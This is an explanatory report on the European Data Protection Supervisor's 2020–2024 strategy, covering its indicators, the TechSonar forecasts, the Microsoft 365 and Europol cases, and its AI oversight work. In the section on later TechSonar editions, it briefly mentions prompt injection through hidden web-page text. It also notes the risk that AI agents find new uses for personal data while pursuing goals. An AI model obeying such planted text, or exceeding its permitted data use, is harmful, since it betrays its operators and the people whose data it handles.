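# The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2020–2024 strategy, "Shaping a Safer Digital Future"

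## The supervisor, the 2020 strategy and how progress was measured

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that checks how European Union institutions handle personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The authority dates from 2004, and its head is also called the European Data Protection Supervisor. On 30 June 2020 the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, published the authority's strategy to the end of 2024. *Shaping a Safer Digital Future* has three pillars (foresight, action and solidarity), each with a long list of commitments. These range from an online course for new EU staff to advice on Europe's digital laws.

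### Tasks and powers

Companies and national authorities in the EU must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national data protection authorities enforce. The EU's own institutions follow a separate law with the same principles, Regulation 2018/1725, which the EDPS enforces. It supervises every EU institution, body, office and agency, including the Commission and the Parliament. Four bodies that work on crime and borders have further data protection rules of their own: Europol (police), Eurojust (judicial cooperation), the European Public Prosecutor's Office and Frontex (the border and coast guard). Wiewiórowski complained in the strategy that these separate rules put unwarranted limits on his powers.

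Supervision is the first of the EDPS's three main jobs. Its staff handle complaints, carry out audits and investigations, and advise institutions that plan risky uses of personal data. They work through the data protection officer each institution must appoint.

The second job is to advise on new laws, though lawmakers are free to ignore the advice. Article 42 of Regulation 2018/1725 obliges the Commission to consult the EDPS on proposals that affect personal data. The EDPS can respond in several ways, which it set out in its annual report for 2021. An opinion gives its main concerns and recommendations on a proposal. Formal comments answer the same kind of request but are usually shorter and more technical. Informal comments go to the Commission before it adopts a proposal and are usually not published. For proposals of particular importance, the EDPS writes a joint opinion with the European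 Data Protection Board (EDPB). It sits on the board with the national authorities and provides the secretariat. The EDPS may also issue an opinion on its own initiative.

The EDPS's third job is to monitor technology. Its staff study new tools early so that supervision and advice keep up with them. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, gave the EDPS a further role as the market surveillance authority for EU institutions' AI systems, which means it checks whether those systems comply with the Act.

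When an investigation shows that an institution has broken the rules, the EDPS can do more than advise. The EDPS's *Mandate Review 2020-2024* (2025) lists the main corrective powers. The Supervisor can

- warn or reprimand the institution;
- order it to comply with a person's request, for example for access to their own data;
- ban a particular use of data, for a time or for good;
- impose a fine;
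- refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

None of these powers applies to private companies. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2022* explains that complaints against private companies, national authorities or international organisations are inadmissible. Most complaints it receives are inadmissible: 302 of 367 in 2022, and 555 of 663 in 2024 according to the EDPS's *2024 Annual Activity Report*. Neither report breaks the inadmissible complaints down by reason, so the number that concerned companies is unknown.

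The EDPS can still affect companies indirectly. It can order an EU institution to change how it uses a supplier's software, which may force the supplier to offer different terms. It can also argue for common enforcement inside the EDPB and press lawmakers to write stricter rules. The strategy placed some emphasis on the first method, because the EDPS believed European public administrations were large enough customers to change business models that conflict with EU law.

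### The strategy of June 2020

Wiewiórowski was already preparing his plans when the Covid-19 pandemic broke out, and it influenced the whole of the final text. Lockdowns had moved work, school and shopping online within weeks, and governments were turning to contact-tracing apps. The EDPS held that data protection law was no obstacle to fighting the virus, since the GDPR allows the use of personal data for public health, including in emergencies. But it worried that surveillance epidemiologists strictly needed could lead to surveillance for other purposes. In the strategy, it therefore committed to making an inventory of the measures EU institutions had introduced during the crisis and to having the temporary ones discarded when it was over.

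Around the time of the pandemic, the EDPS saw four trends. The first was global competition over standards. The EDPS expected most of the world to have a general data protection law soon, so the EU could no longer count on being the only driver of such legislation. The industry that tracked people through third-party cookies might also find new ways to identify them. The second trend was widespread surveillance. Facial recognition could discourage lawful protest, and the EDPS expected police and courts to use predictive software routinely. The third was the post-Covid world, in which the EDPS expected employers and schools to collect more data, and economic pressure to tempt organisations to cut costs at the expense of people's rights, with the vulnerable hit hardest. The fourth was sovereignty. China, Russia and India had moved to control the data and infrastructure on their territory, and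 Europe had to decide how far to follow.

Each pillar of the strategy has one stated objective and two headings.

Under "foresight", the EDPS wanted to become a "recognised and respected centre of expertise" on how digital technology affects privacy and data protection. The heading "smart" covers knowledge and staff. The EDPS planned to follow and intervene in court cases, publish digests of case law, host visiting researchers and train newcomers to the EU institutions. "Trends" covers technology, including artificial intelligence, and related legal advice. Under this heading, the EDPS also committed to systematically asking institutions to explain the risks of any new technology they meant to deploy.

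The action pillar aimed to help EU institutions "lead by example in safeguarding digital rights and responsible data processing". Its "Tools" heading covers the use of enforcement powers against tracking on the institutions' websites, and an effort to make the institutions, including the EDPS itself, less dependent on monopoly software suppliers. The "Coherence" heading concerns consistent rules and enforcement across Europe. Under it, the EDPS backed a pool of experts within the EDPB to help national authorities with large cases.

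Under solidarity, the EDPS promised a "positive vision of digitisation that enables us to value and respect all individuals". Under the first solidarity heading, "justice", it committed to protecting vulnerable people, such as children and displaced people at the EU's external border, and to defending the independence of data protection authorities. "Sustainability" is an unusual heading for a privacy regulator. The EDPS argued that collecting less data also reduces energy use and electronic waste, and that researchers working in the public interest should have regulated access to data that a few powerful companies now hold.

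Digital solidarity, the idea behind this last pillar, is the EDPS's name for making data and technology work for everyone in Europe, especially the most vulnerable. It differs from digital sovereignty, which the strategy also favours within limits and which concerns control of data. Under digital sovereignty, data generated in Europe should create value for European companies and individuals, and organisations that share European values should process it, though the EDPS rejected "artificial geographical borders" for data. Solidarity is about who benefits and who is harmed. An advertising company based in Europe that profiled everyone who visited a website would keep the revenue in Europe but would still be at odds with solidarity, because the EDPS wanted to end business models built on constant surveillance and targeting, wherever the owner is based.

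Wiewiórowski proposed to promote digital solidarity through measures well beyond data protection enforcement, in industrial policy, taxation and international trade. Others make the decisions in all three areas, so the EDPS could do its part perfectly and still see no change on much of this pillar.

### What would count as success

The strategy contains dates but no numerical targets. All its objectives were to be reached by the end of 2024, and some commitments had their own dates, including a 2022 conference on people's rights after the pandemic and a contribution to the review of Regulation 2018/1725, due in April 2022. It is easy to check whether the conference took place, but much harder to judge whether the world recognised the GDPR "as a model for all democracies" by 2025, which was another dated aim. A large share of the commitments begin with verbs such as "promote", "encourage"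 and "advocate", which have no natural end point.

That became visible in 2022, when EDPS staff held a mid-term review, counted 57 objectives in the strategy and judged the state of each. According to the EDPS, 15 were accomplished, 40 were ongoing and 2 were at an early stage. The EDPS called this substantial progress, and it may have been, but seven in ten objectives were "ongoing", which can describe a task that is nearly done or one that has no end point.

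The EDPS used yearly figures, called key performance indicators, to monitor its progress against the strategy's main objectives. The mandate review, published in March 2025, has a chapter headed "Key Performance Indicators 2020-2024", but its table stops at 2023. The last two columns below come from the activity report for 2024, except for the follower total, which uses the more exact figures in the EDPS's *Annual Report 2024*.

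| Indicator | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Target for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-monitoring cases | 9 | 16 | 13 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Cross-disciplinary policy activities | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| International cases with a substantial written contribution | 42 | 17 | 27 | 36 | 38 | 10 |
| EDPB files led or co-drafted | none given | 23 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Opinions on Commission proposals, joint opinions included | 6, plus 25 formal comments | 17 | 31 | 56 | 25 | 25 |
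| Audits and visits | none given | 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Social media followers | 62,970 | 77,839 | about 100,600 | 110,293 | 115,464 | 2023 result + 10% |
| Posts filled | 71% (probably an error) | 88% | 86.9% | 95.65% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Budget spent | 72.97% | 86.12% | 98.2% | 96% | 96% | 90% |

The EDPS reported that in 2024 it had met or beaten every target except the one for followers. It took this as confirming a "positive trend" in carrying out its strategic objectives.

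The nine indicators count output rather than its effects. The audit indicator, for example, records how many audits the EDPS carried out in a year, whether or not the institutions changed anything afterwards. The number of opinions does not depend mainly on the EDPS, because the Commission must request an Article 42 opinion before the EDPS can issue one. The score therefore rises and falls with the amount of legislation, regardless of how good the advice is or whether lawmakers adopt the recommendations. The share of the budget spent was low in 2020 largely because the pandemic had stopped official travel. The number of cross-disciplinary activities was exactly eight in each of the five years, so it carries almost no information.

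One earlier indicator came closer to measuring effect. It was one of eight in the annual report for 2020 (EDPS, 2021) and was meant to measure how satisfied data protection officers and others in the EU institutions were with the EDPS's guidance and cooperation, with a target of 70%. The EDPS did not measure this in 2020 because most training had moved online and it could not guarantee anonymous answers. When it revised the indicators at the end of that year, it dropped this one from the 2021 list. Satisfaction is a weak proxy for better protection of personal data, but this was the only indicator that would have relied on people outside the EDPS to judge its work.

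The targets were also lenient. The target for technology monitoring was ten cases in 2021 and 2022 and five in 2024, so the EDPS could halve its output in a year, from 20 cases to 10, and still report twice its target. For opinions, the target in 2021 and 2022 was the previous year's result. In 2024 it was a fixed 25, which the EDPS met exactly. Under the earlier rule the target would have been 56, and the EDPS would have fallen far short. A fixed target is arguably fairer because the Commission controls the flow of requests, but the change means that success under one rule can't be compared with success under the other.

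Several rows of the table cannot be compared across years, because the EDPS changed what it counted. The 42 international cases of 2020 included work within the EDPB, which had its own row from 2021, so at least part of the fall to 17 comes from the change in counting. The mandate review's figure of 71% of posts filled in 2020 looks like a mistake. The original table for that year has no such indicator, and its 71% is for staff satisfaction, against a target of 75%. The rise from 71% to 95.65% should therefore not be quoted as growth in occupancy. There is a smaller uncertainty about the audits of 2022, as that year's annual report gives six in its text but four, plus one visit, in its table. This is probably because inspectors examined three large databases at a single agency in one trip, which could be counted as one audit or three.

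Advice to lawmakers is counted least consistently. The EDPS answered 88 formal consultations in 2021, up from 27 in 2020, but the row for opinions falls from 31 items to 17 because the 2020 figure includes formal comments and the 2021 figure leaves them out. The figure of 27 also does not quite match the 31 in the earlier report. The 88 answers consisted of 12 opinions and 76 formal comments, and there were also five joint opinions. When the EDPS (2022) presented the year's work to a committee of the European Parliament, it described the 88 answers as "opinions (or so called formal comments)".

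Later totals use an even broader definition. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives 116 responses for that year, including informal comments and own-initiative opinions. The EDPS gives 97 for 2024, also including informal comments. The rise from 88 to 116 may be due entirely to the broader definition, but the fall from 116 to 97 is probably real, since it matches the drop in opinions.

The only target missed in 2024, for social media followers, was also missed because of a change of this kind. The 2023 total included 6,658 followers on EU Voice and EU Video, two open-source platforms that the EDPS was trying out, and the 2024 total leaves them out. On X (formerly Twitter), LinkedIn and YouTube together, the number of followers grew by 11%, enough to meet the target. The EDPS instead blamed slow growth on X, where it did lose about 550 followers.

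The mandate review is a self-assessment. The EDPS chose the indicators, supplied the figures and wrote the account, with a foreword by the Supervisor whose term it covers. Outsiders also check the institution, but they look mostly at money and management. The European Parliament decides each year whether to approve how EU bodies have spent their money, a procedure known as discharge, and in a resolution from that procedure it called for "performance-based budgeting" (European Parliament, 2025). Auditors examine the accounts and internal controls. There is better evidence of the strategy's effect on people's data in what institutions did after an EDPS decision, in the final text of EU laws and in the judgments of the Court of Justice.

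## Foresight: anticipating AI and other new technologies

The strategy defines foresight as taking "the long-term view of trends" in data protection and in the law, society and technology around it. The aim was to study a technology early, while its developers could still change the design. This is harder than monitoring a technology already in use. A supervisor examining an institution's video-conferencing software can study the product, the contract and perhaps some complaints. Without such evidence, someone practising foresight compares several plausible futures to prepare for more than one.

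In the strategy, the EDPS made three main promises on AI: to keep publishing reports on emerging technology, to help develop the capacity to audit and assess machine learning, and to give guidance on the use of personal data in AI and automated decision-making. The strategy lists the reports under its foresight pillar, and the audits and guidance under its action pillar. But the three depend on each other, since staff need to understand a machine-learning system to audit it.

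### The engineering network, TechDispatch and TechSonar

The EDPS created one of its tools for this work, the Internet Privacy Engineering Network, in 2014 to bring technical knowledge into data protection. The network holds events on how to build privacy into software. One in June 2021 dealt with synthetic data, artificial records that share the statistical properties of real ones. Another, which the EDPS listed among its work for 2024, dealt with automated decision-making.

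TechDispatch is a series of longer studies, each on a single technology. It has covered contact-tracing apps (2020), software that reads emotions from faces (May 2021) and card payments (December 2021).

The EDPS launched its forecasting tool, TechSonar, in September 2021. Each year, staff choose five or six technologies they expect to become important and write a short chapter on each, covering its likely benefits and risks for personal data. *TechSonar 2021-2022 Report* (Kampouraki, Riemann et al., 2021) presents the tool as a broad survey to guide the deeper work done in TechDispatch. Ideas also came to TechSonar from the engineering network, which had discussed synthetic data six months before staff chose it as a TechSonar trend.

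### How TechSonar selects its trends

The choice of technologies rests on staff judgement, or what the EDPS's *TechSonar* page calls "the collective intelligence of the EDPS staff". In 2021, a coordinator scanned the field for early signs of change and drew up a list of technologies. A task force of technology, legal and policy staff then discussed possible futures and chose the technologies they thought would have the most impact in the coming year. A volunteer called a "Tech Champion" wrote the chapter on each one, colleagues reviewed it, and the champion kept following the subject after publication. The EDPS chose a one-year horizon because it wanted its staff to benefit at once in their daily work, though a year is a short time for a pillar defined by the long-term view.

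In 2022 the team added data analysis to its selection process. *TechSonar 2022-2023 Report* (Anders, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a text-mining tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that searched 53 million scientific publications, 27 million patent applications and 87,000 EU-funded research projects. The coordinator used its results, along with newsletters, trend reports and market analyses, to shortlist 15 technologies. Each received a "Privacy Risk Ratio", which combined a qualitative and a quantitative assessment of the danger to personal data, and a score estimating how fast its world market would grow. The task force then debated the results and picked five. The team deliberately left the final choice to people and used the data only as support.

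The growth score is less solid than it looks because it depends on market analysts' forecasts. A compound annual growth rate is the final value divided by the starting value, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. For AI agents, the EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) quotes a market estimate of $3.6 billion in 2024 and a forecast of nearly $171 billion in 2034, equivalent to growth of about 47% a year. A technology that analysts have not yet named or priced would have no score.

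The EDPS changed the method again in 2023. According to the *TechSonar 2023-2024 report* (2023), colleagues from the policy and supervision units now proposed six candidates for the coming year, while the coordinator shortlisted ten for a new horizon of three to five years. The task force was supposed to reduce these to six, though the report has only five chapters. In the 2025 edition, the EDPS did not mention the text-mining tool when describing the method and said that only its own staff took part.

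### When large language models appeared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. They are a good test of TechSonar because they spread quickly and use a lot of personal data. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Edition | Date | Trends chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | December 2021 | Smart vaccination certificates; synthetic data; central bank digital currency; shops without checkouts; continuous biometric authentication; digital therapeutics (treatment through software) |
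| 2022–2023 | 10 November 2022 | Fake news detection; the metaverse; synthetic data; federated learning; central bank digital currency |
| 2023–2024 | 4 December 2023 | **Large language models**; digital identity wallets; internet of behaviours; extended reality; deepfake detection |
| 2025 | 15 November 2024 | Retrieval-augmented generation; on-device AI; machine unlearning; multimodal AI; scalable oversight (AI that monitors other AI); neuro-symbolic AI |
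| 2025–2026 | 25 November 2025 | Agentic AI; AI companions; automated exam monitoring; AI-driven personalised learning; coding assistants; confidential computing |
| Sixth edition | Autumn 2026 | Internet of Bodies; AI integration protocols; AI-based employee monitoring; provenance of digital content; online age checks; post-quantum cryptography |

Neither of the first two editions has a chapter on language models. The 2022 edition came out 20 days before ChatGPT and was meant to cover the year ahead, so by the EDPS's own standard it missed the most important development of 2023. A chapter on language models appeared only when ChatGPT was a year old, and by then the EDPS was monitoring the technology rather than anticipating it. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 data protection authorities, had already adopted a resolution on generative AI, which the chapter's author,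 Xabier Lareo, listed as further reading.

The same reading list suggests that the EDPS could have anticipated language models. It includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design these models use), a 2020 paper on how they improve with size, and a 2021 paper on adapting them with less computation. All three predate the first TechSonar. Yet the task force gave the metaverse a chapter and language models none, although language models already worked and Christian Ivanov, who wrote the metaverse chapter, admitted there was no agreed view of what metaverse platforms would look like. The weak points were probably the shortlist, which depended on what one coordinator noticed, and the growth score, which favours technologies that, like the metaverse, already have a market and a name. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because the text-mining tool searched millions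 of papers in 2022.

The method also had no way to detect such a miss. The EDPS picked synthetic data and central bank digital currency in both 2021 and 2022. This overlap is better evidence of consistency than of validity, since an office that repeats much the same procedure after a year is likely to repeat some of its answers, but Anders and colleagues took it as "confirmation of the validity of the methodology". To validate the method, the EDPS would have to compare old picks with later events, and none of the descriptions it published in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 includes that step. The 2023 version also dropped continuous monitoring by the champions from the list of phases.

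The EDPS did pick synthetic data in 2021 and federated learning in 2022. In federated learning, many devices train a model together by sharing its parameters while keeping their data local. Both techniques can reduce the personal data needed to train AI, so the EDPS was already thinking about training data. In the 2021 chapter on synthetic data, Vítor Bernardo also warned that an attacker might work out whether a particular record had been used to train a model, a risk that applies to language models too.

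The chapters on synthetic data and federated learning deserve partial credit as foresight. Both technologies are mainly remedies, and the chapters did not prepare readers for the problems Lareo described in 2023. Developers had trained language models on text scraped from the web, and one widely used collection covered more than three billion pages. The models could produce false statements about real people. People might be unable to get such data corrected or deleted, because what a model learns is spread across billions of parameters, with no separate record to edit.

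To anticipate the widespread use of language models, the EDPS only had to notice that the technology already existed and consider what would happen if many people used it. It did not have to foresee the success of one product, which would also be unfair to expect of a small team. Wiewiórowski himself wrote in the 2022 edition that foresight cannot predict the pace of change and should prepare for a range of plausible scenarios. Widespread use of language models was surely a plausible scenario.

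### Later editions and outside opinion

After 2023, the choice of trends shifted heavily towards AI. In the foreword to the EDPS's *TechSonar 2025 Report* (2024), Wiewiórowski wrote that he had devoted the whole edition to AI because of the EDPS's new role under the AI Act. The EDPS therefore chose trends based on its own workload as well as its view of the future. Some of the technologies were already on the market, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

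These chapters can still be useful to an institution about to buy a system. The chapter on retrieval opens with an invented car rental company whose chatbot can search old accident files. A user asks increasingly specific questions about accidents in the French town of Agde, until the chatbot reveals that a police report recorded a positive test for driving under the influence. The chapter also explains how hidden text on a web page can give a model instructions its operator never intended.

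In the 2025 edition, Andy Goldstein distinguished single AI agents, which carry out simple tasks with tools such as search engines, from "agentic AI", which coordinates several agents towards a larger goal. He wrote that genuinely autonomous systems able to manage complex business processes had "not yet been successfully implemented", and expected specialised agents to come first. His assessment was soon out of date, as general-purpose models were working in large teams of agents by late 2026. The EDPS had picked the right subject this time but underestimated how quickly it would develop. Goldstein's account of the risks has remained more accurate. Those risks include an agent finding new uses for personal data while pursuing its goal, and uncertainty over whether the developer, the organisation or the user is responsible for any harm.

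The EDPS announced the sixth edition in autumn 2026. Only two of its six topics have AI in their names, so the scope has widened again. One of them, AI integration protocols, probably continues from Goldstein's chapter on emerging standards for connecting agents.

There is little outside opinion of TechSonar, but it is favourable. The Global Privacy Assembly gave it an innovation award in 2023, a few weeks before the first edition to cover language models. The award came from fellow regulators, in a forum where the EDPS says it takes a leading part, and does not show that the forecasts were accurate. Other coverage mainly summarises the reports. Riehle's *TechSonar Report 2022-2023* summarises the second edition for the legal journal eucrim, and *2025*, from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), presents the 2025 trends to Polish readers.

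### Preparing for AI inside the EU institutions

While the EDPS used TechSonar to track technology trends outside the EU institutions, staff inside them were starting to use generative AI. The EDPS issued guidelines for them in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and so kept much of its promise to provide guidance on AI. The engineering network discussed automated decision-making at its event that year, but this did not give institutions guidance they could apply.

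The EDPS made slower progress on audits. In the strategy, it had promised to help build strong capabilities for auditing machine learning. Almost five years later, in its mandate review of March 2025, it wrote that it had "started working on" adapting its audit policies and procedures to new technologies, including AI.

The EDPS did most of the organisational work in 2024, as it prepared for its role under the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS* reports that the EDPS launched an AI strategy in May, based on governance, risk management and supervision, and created an AI Unit in October. It also set up a network of AI correspondents, who are contact points in their own institutions. TechSonar's "Trend Correspondents" are a separate group who work for the EDPS.

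It is unclear when the AI Unit began. In a press release on its annual report for 2025, the EDPS (2026) counted the unit among that year's achievements. The EDPS may have decided to create the unit in October 2024, with work starting the following year. The unit was active by November 2025, when its staff were helping to propose trends for TechSonar.

By then, the EDPS had begun to apply its preparations to actual AI systems. In 2025 it launched a pilot "regulatory sandbox", in which EU institutions can test AI systems under its guidance. In June 2026 its newsletter featured recommendations on a chatbot for the EU's visa platform, according to a repost of EDPS (2026) news. The sandbox and the recommendations matter more than another strategy document because they give the EDPS a chance to influence a system before the public depends on it. It is not yet clear whether the institutions changed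 any system as a result.

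## Action and solidarity: enforcing the rules on EU institutions

The remaining two pillars are action (tools for institutions and coherent enforcement) and solidarity (privacy for everyone and sustainable use of data). Both can be tested largely by checking whether institutions changed what they did after receiving an order, which is easier than checking foresight.

The EDPS kept some of its promises through routine work. For example, its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that staff audited 21 institutional websites for security and tracking, and closed the follow-up in September 2025 without re-checking every point. The promises were much harder to keep when the EDPS faced a supplier the institutions could hardly do without, or a police agency that lawmakers supported.

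### Microsoft 365

Microsoft was the obvious test of the promise to reduce dependence on monopoly software suppliers. EU institutions can buy its software through a shared licensing agreement, and the Commission leads the contracting.

About two weeks after the strategy appeared, the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment struck down the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The EDPS ordered the institutions to map and report their transfers. In May 2021 it opened two investigations, one into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 and the other into cloud services that institutions bought from Amazon and Microsoft under the "Cloud II" contracts.

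On 8 March 2024, after an investigation of almost three years, the EDPS found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the rules in three areas. The EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) sets these out in an annex. The table compares the findings with the changes the EDPS later accepted. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

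| Issue | Finding in March 2024 | Change accepted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The contract did not specify clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and why | The Commission specified the data and purposes and gave Microsoft binding instructions |
| Transfers abroad | The Commission had not worked out which data went to whom, in which countries | The contract lists the permitted countries, and Microsoft undertook to place more staff and data centres in the EU |
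| Disclosure to governments | The Commission had not assessed the laws of all the countries where data might go | Only EU or national law may require disclosure of data processed in the EEA; elsewhere foreign law may, if it gives equivalent protection |

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply with two orders. The Commission had to stop all data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries outside the EEA that lacked an "adequacy decision", a formal finding that a country protects personal data to EU standards. It also had to bring its use of the software into line with Regulation 2018/1725. The EDPS did not ban the software or impose a fine, and it allowed nine months so as not to disrupt the Commission's public tasks. The United States had regained an adequacy decision for certified companies in 2023, so the suspension mainly affected flows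 to other countries.

The Commission and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary both challenged the decision at the General Court (cases T-262/24 and T-265/24). Meanwhile, the Commission worked on compliance and submitted its report three days before the deadline. After seven months of further exchanges, Wiewiórowski (2025) wrote in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the software. The EDPS announced the closure on 28 July 2025, and the Commission and Microsoft dropped their court cases the same day. The EDPS took this as confirming the relevance of its findings, but no judge ruled on them, so the EDPS's reading of the law remains untested.

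The result supports the strategy's premise that the institutions have power as customers. Microsoft accepted new contract terms and changed how it provides the service. The Commission then offered the improved terms to other institutions under the same agreement.

Wiewiórowski closed the Microsoft 365 case before all the measures were in place, counting those "implemented or scheduled". The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) states that the EDPS had checked compliance only with the provisions at issue in the 2024 decision. The EDPS also accepted less than it had ordered. In March 2024, it told the Commission to suspend all data flows to countries without an adequacy decision. In July 2025, it accepted that some could continue in exceptional cases, to countries named in the contract, under a legal exception for important reasons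 of public interest. The Commission and Microsoft had documented that such transfers were few and occasional.

PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* makes a more basic criticism. Seven weeks before the EDPS announced the closure, Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, testified under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never reach US authorities without French approval. This does not contradict everything the EDPS found, because a contract can forbid a disclosure without exempting a company from American law. But Wiewiórowski concluded that the Commission had "ensured" that no unauthorised disclosures would take place, and "ensured" is a strong word when the safeguard depends partly on what Microsoft would do if a US court ordered it to disclose data.

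Dependence itself changed little. The Commission is still a Microsoft customer, though on better terms. An earlier case came closer to the original promise. On 1 April 2022 the EDPS reprimanded Frontex, the border agency, for moving to the cloud without assessing the risks properly and in good time. Frontex had chosen Microsoft 365 but could not show that it had considered whether other products would meet its needs while complying with data protection law. The EDPS ordered Frontex to review its risk assessment and its records, but did not order it to change supplier.

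The EDPS closed the Cloud II investigation in February 2025 without ruling on whether the institutions had complied. It cited limited resources, other priorities and the need for consistency while the Microsoft cases were before the court. Those cases ended within six months of the closure. The EDPS also said that institutions had become more aware of their duties and that it might reopen the matter.

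### Open-source alternatives

The EDPS also tried to show that institutions could manage without the dominant suppliers. In February 2023 it began testing Nextcloud, open-source software for sharing files, sending messages and making video calls, together with Collabora Online for editing documents. Anyone may inspect and adapt open-source code, and an institution can choose who hosts the software. The pilot was reasonable for the EDPS's own office but too small to show whether the Commission, with its tens of thousands of staff, could do the same.

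In April 2022, the EDPS launched two social media platforms for EU institutions, EU Voice and EU Video, as a pilot. They ran on Mastodon and PeerTube, open-source alternatives to X and YouTube that do not depend on profiling their users. Free software removed the need for a large supplier, but the platforms still needed funding for servers and staff. The EDPS closed both in May 2024. Its report for 2025 gives the end of the pilot phase as the reason for closing EU Voice, but the EDPS also lacked the resources to continue and found no other institution to take the platforms over.

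In 2025 the EDPS reopened its own account on Mastodon and recovered about 6,200 followers from EU Voice. It ended the year with 6,211 followers there, against 28,102 on X and 90,838 on LinkedIn. Most of its audience is therefore still on large commercial platforms of the kind it wanted to depend on less. Other institutions also use Mastodon. A post by CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre, shares a Court of Justice announcement posted on a server under the EU's own web domain. Institutions have thus kept using the network after the EU Voice pilot ended, though the pilot may not be the reason.

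### Coherent enforcement across Europe

In December 2020 the EDPB agreed to create the pool of experts that the strategy had backed. The pool's projects have included a free tool for auditing websites, which the EDPB released in January 2024.

The EDPS also joined the EDPB's coordinated actions, in which several authorities examine the same problem at the same time. The Microsoft 365 investigation was part of its contribution to the 2022 action on public bodies' use of cloud services. The 2024 action dealt with people's right to see their own data, and the EDPS's *Press & Publications* page lists its January 2025 findings for EU institutions.

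At an EDPS conference in June 2022, Wiewiórowski went further and argued for enforcement at European level in the most important cases. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases, which gives Ireland responsibility for many of the largest technology firms. Lawmakers chose a smaller reform in 2025, adopting common procedures and deadlines for cross-border cases but leaving national authorities in the lead.

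### Europol and the deletion order

Europol was the hardest case under the solidarity pillar. National police forces send the agency very large datasets, which can include everything on a seized phone or computer. Many of the people whose data they contain have no connection with crime. Europol was supposed to sort the data by category of person, such as suspect, witness or victim, and keep only what its rules allowed.

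The EDPS began an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and admonished it in September 2020 for continuing to store large volumes of unsorted data. Europol took some measures but set no suitable time limit for the work, so the EDPS imposed one on 3 January 2022. Europol would have six months to filter each new dataset, after which it must erase whatever it had not categorised. It had a year to do the same for the data it already held.

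Before that one-year period ended, the Parliament and the Council amended Europol's founding regulation, and the changes came into force on 28 June 2022. They in effect overrode the order through two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, which allowed Europol to keep processing the older data under certain conditions.

The EDPS objected that the new provisions retroactively removed a protection for people whose data reached Europol. Under the old rules, they could expect Europol to check for a link to crime within six months or erase the data. The EDPS also feared for its independence, because a supervisor that expects lawmakers to reverse an unwelcome order may start to consider politics before issuing one.

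The second objection is weaker than the first. Lawmakers are entitled to change the rules that a supervisor enforces, and its view of how long police work should take does not bind them. But it is troubling that they changed the rules for data Europol already held, after the EDPS had found that keeping it was unlawful.

Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reports that the EDPS asked the EU courts on 16 September 2022 to annul both provisions. A year later the General Court dismissed the action (T-578/22) without examining the merits. According to Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible*, it held that the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS. The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, whose role is to propose a solution to the Court of Justice, concluded that the provisions concerned the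 EDPS directly and individually, which gave it the right to sue. On 17 November 2026 the Court disagreed and dismissed the appeal (C-698/23 P).

The judgment is about who may bring such a case. The EU treaties allow the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the member states to challenge a law without showing that it affects them. Most others, including companies and private individuals, must show that it does. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reports that the judges did not regard the EDPS as a constitutional body, so it had to prove that the law directly affected its own legal position. The Court held that it had not done so, because it had formally lost no powers.

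The Court did not decide whether the 2022 provisions are valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. Those questions could still come before it in another case, such as one brought by someone whose data Europol holds.

Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish digital rights foundation, argues in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless. This goes too far, because the EDPS can still influence what Europol does. Europol must consult the EDPS before it introduces risky new processing, and the EDPS issued eight opinions in response to such requests in 2025. One consultation concerned a tool to find faces in images and blur those of children. Europol paused it because of unresolved questions about the legal basis for adjusting the model with publicly available data. But Alexandersson is right that the ruling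 leaves a serious gap, because lawmakers can cancel the practical effect of an EDPS order and the EDPS may be unable to get a court to review what they did.

The gap could soon matter again. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law for Europol. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, argues that it would expand the agency's work with private companies and its role in exchanging police data without fixing existing weaknesses in accountability. In July, the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law (Computer Weekly, *Complaint urges ban on 'unlawful' Europol processing of personal data*, 2026). The EDPS still has the power to do so.

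### Migrants and Frontex

The EDPS named asylum seekers among the people its strategy was meant to protect. The Frontex reprimand of April 2022 concerned office software, so it did little for them directly. The cases that concern migrants came later and progressed slowly.

Frontex officers interview people whom they intercept at the EU's external borders. In October 2022 the EDPS audited these "debriefing" interviews and what happened to the information afterwards. It made 32 recommendations and had serious concerns about whether the interviews were fair and who was responsible for the data. A visit to the Greek island of Lesvos in 2023 confirmed these concerns. The EDPS opened a formal investigation in 2024 and sent Frontex a preliminary list of suspected breaches in 2025. It had not reached a final decision by the end of 2025, more than three years after the audit.

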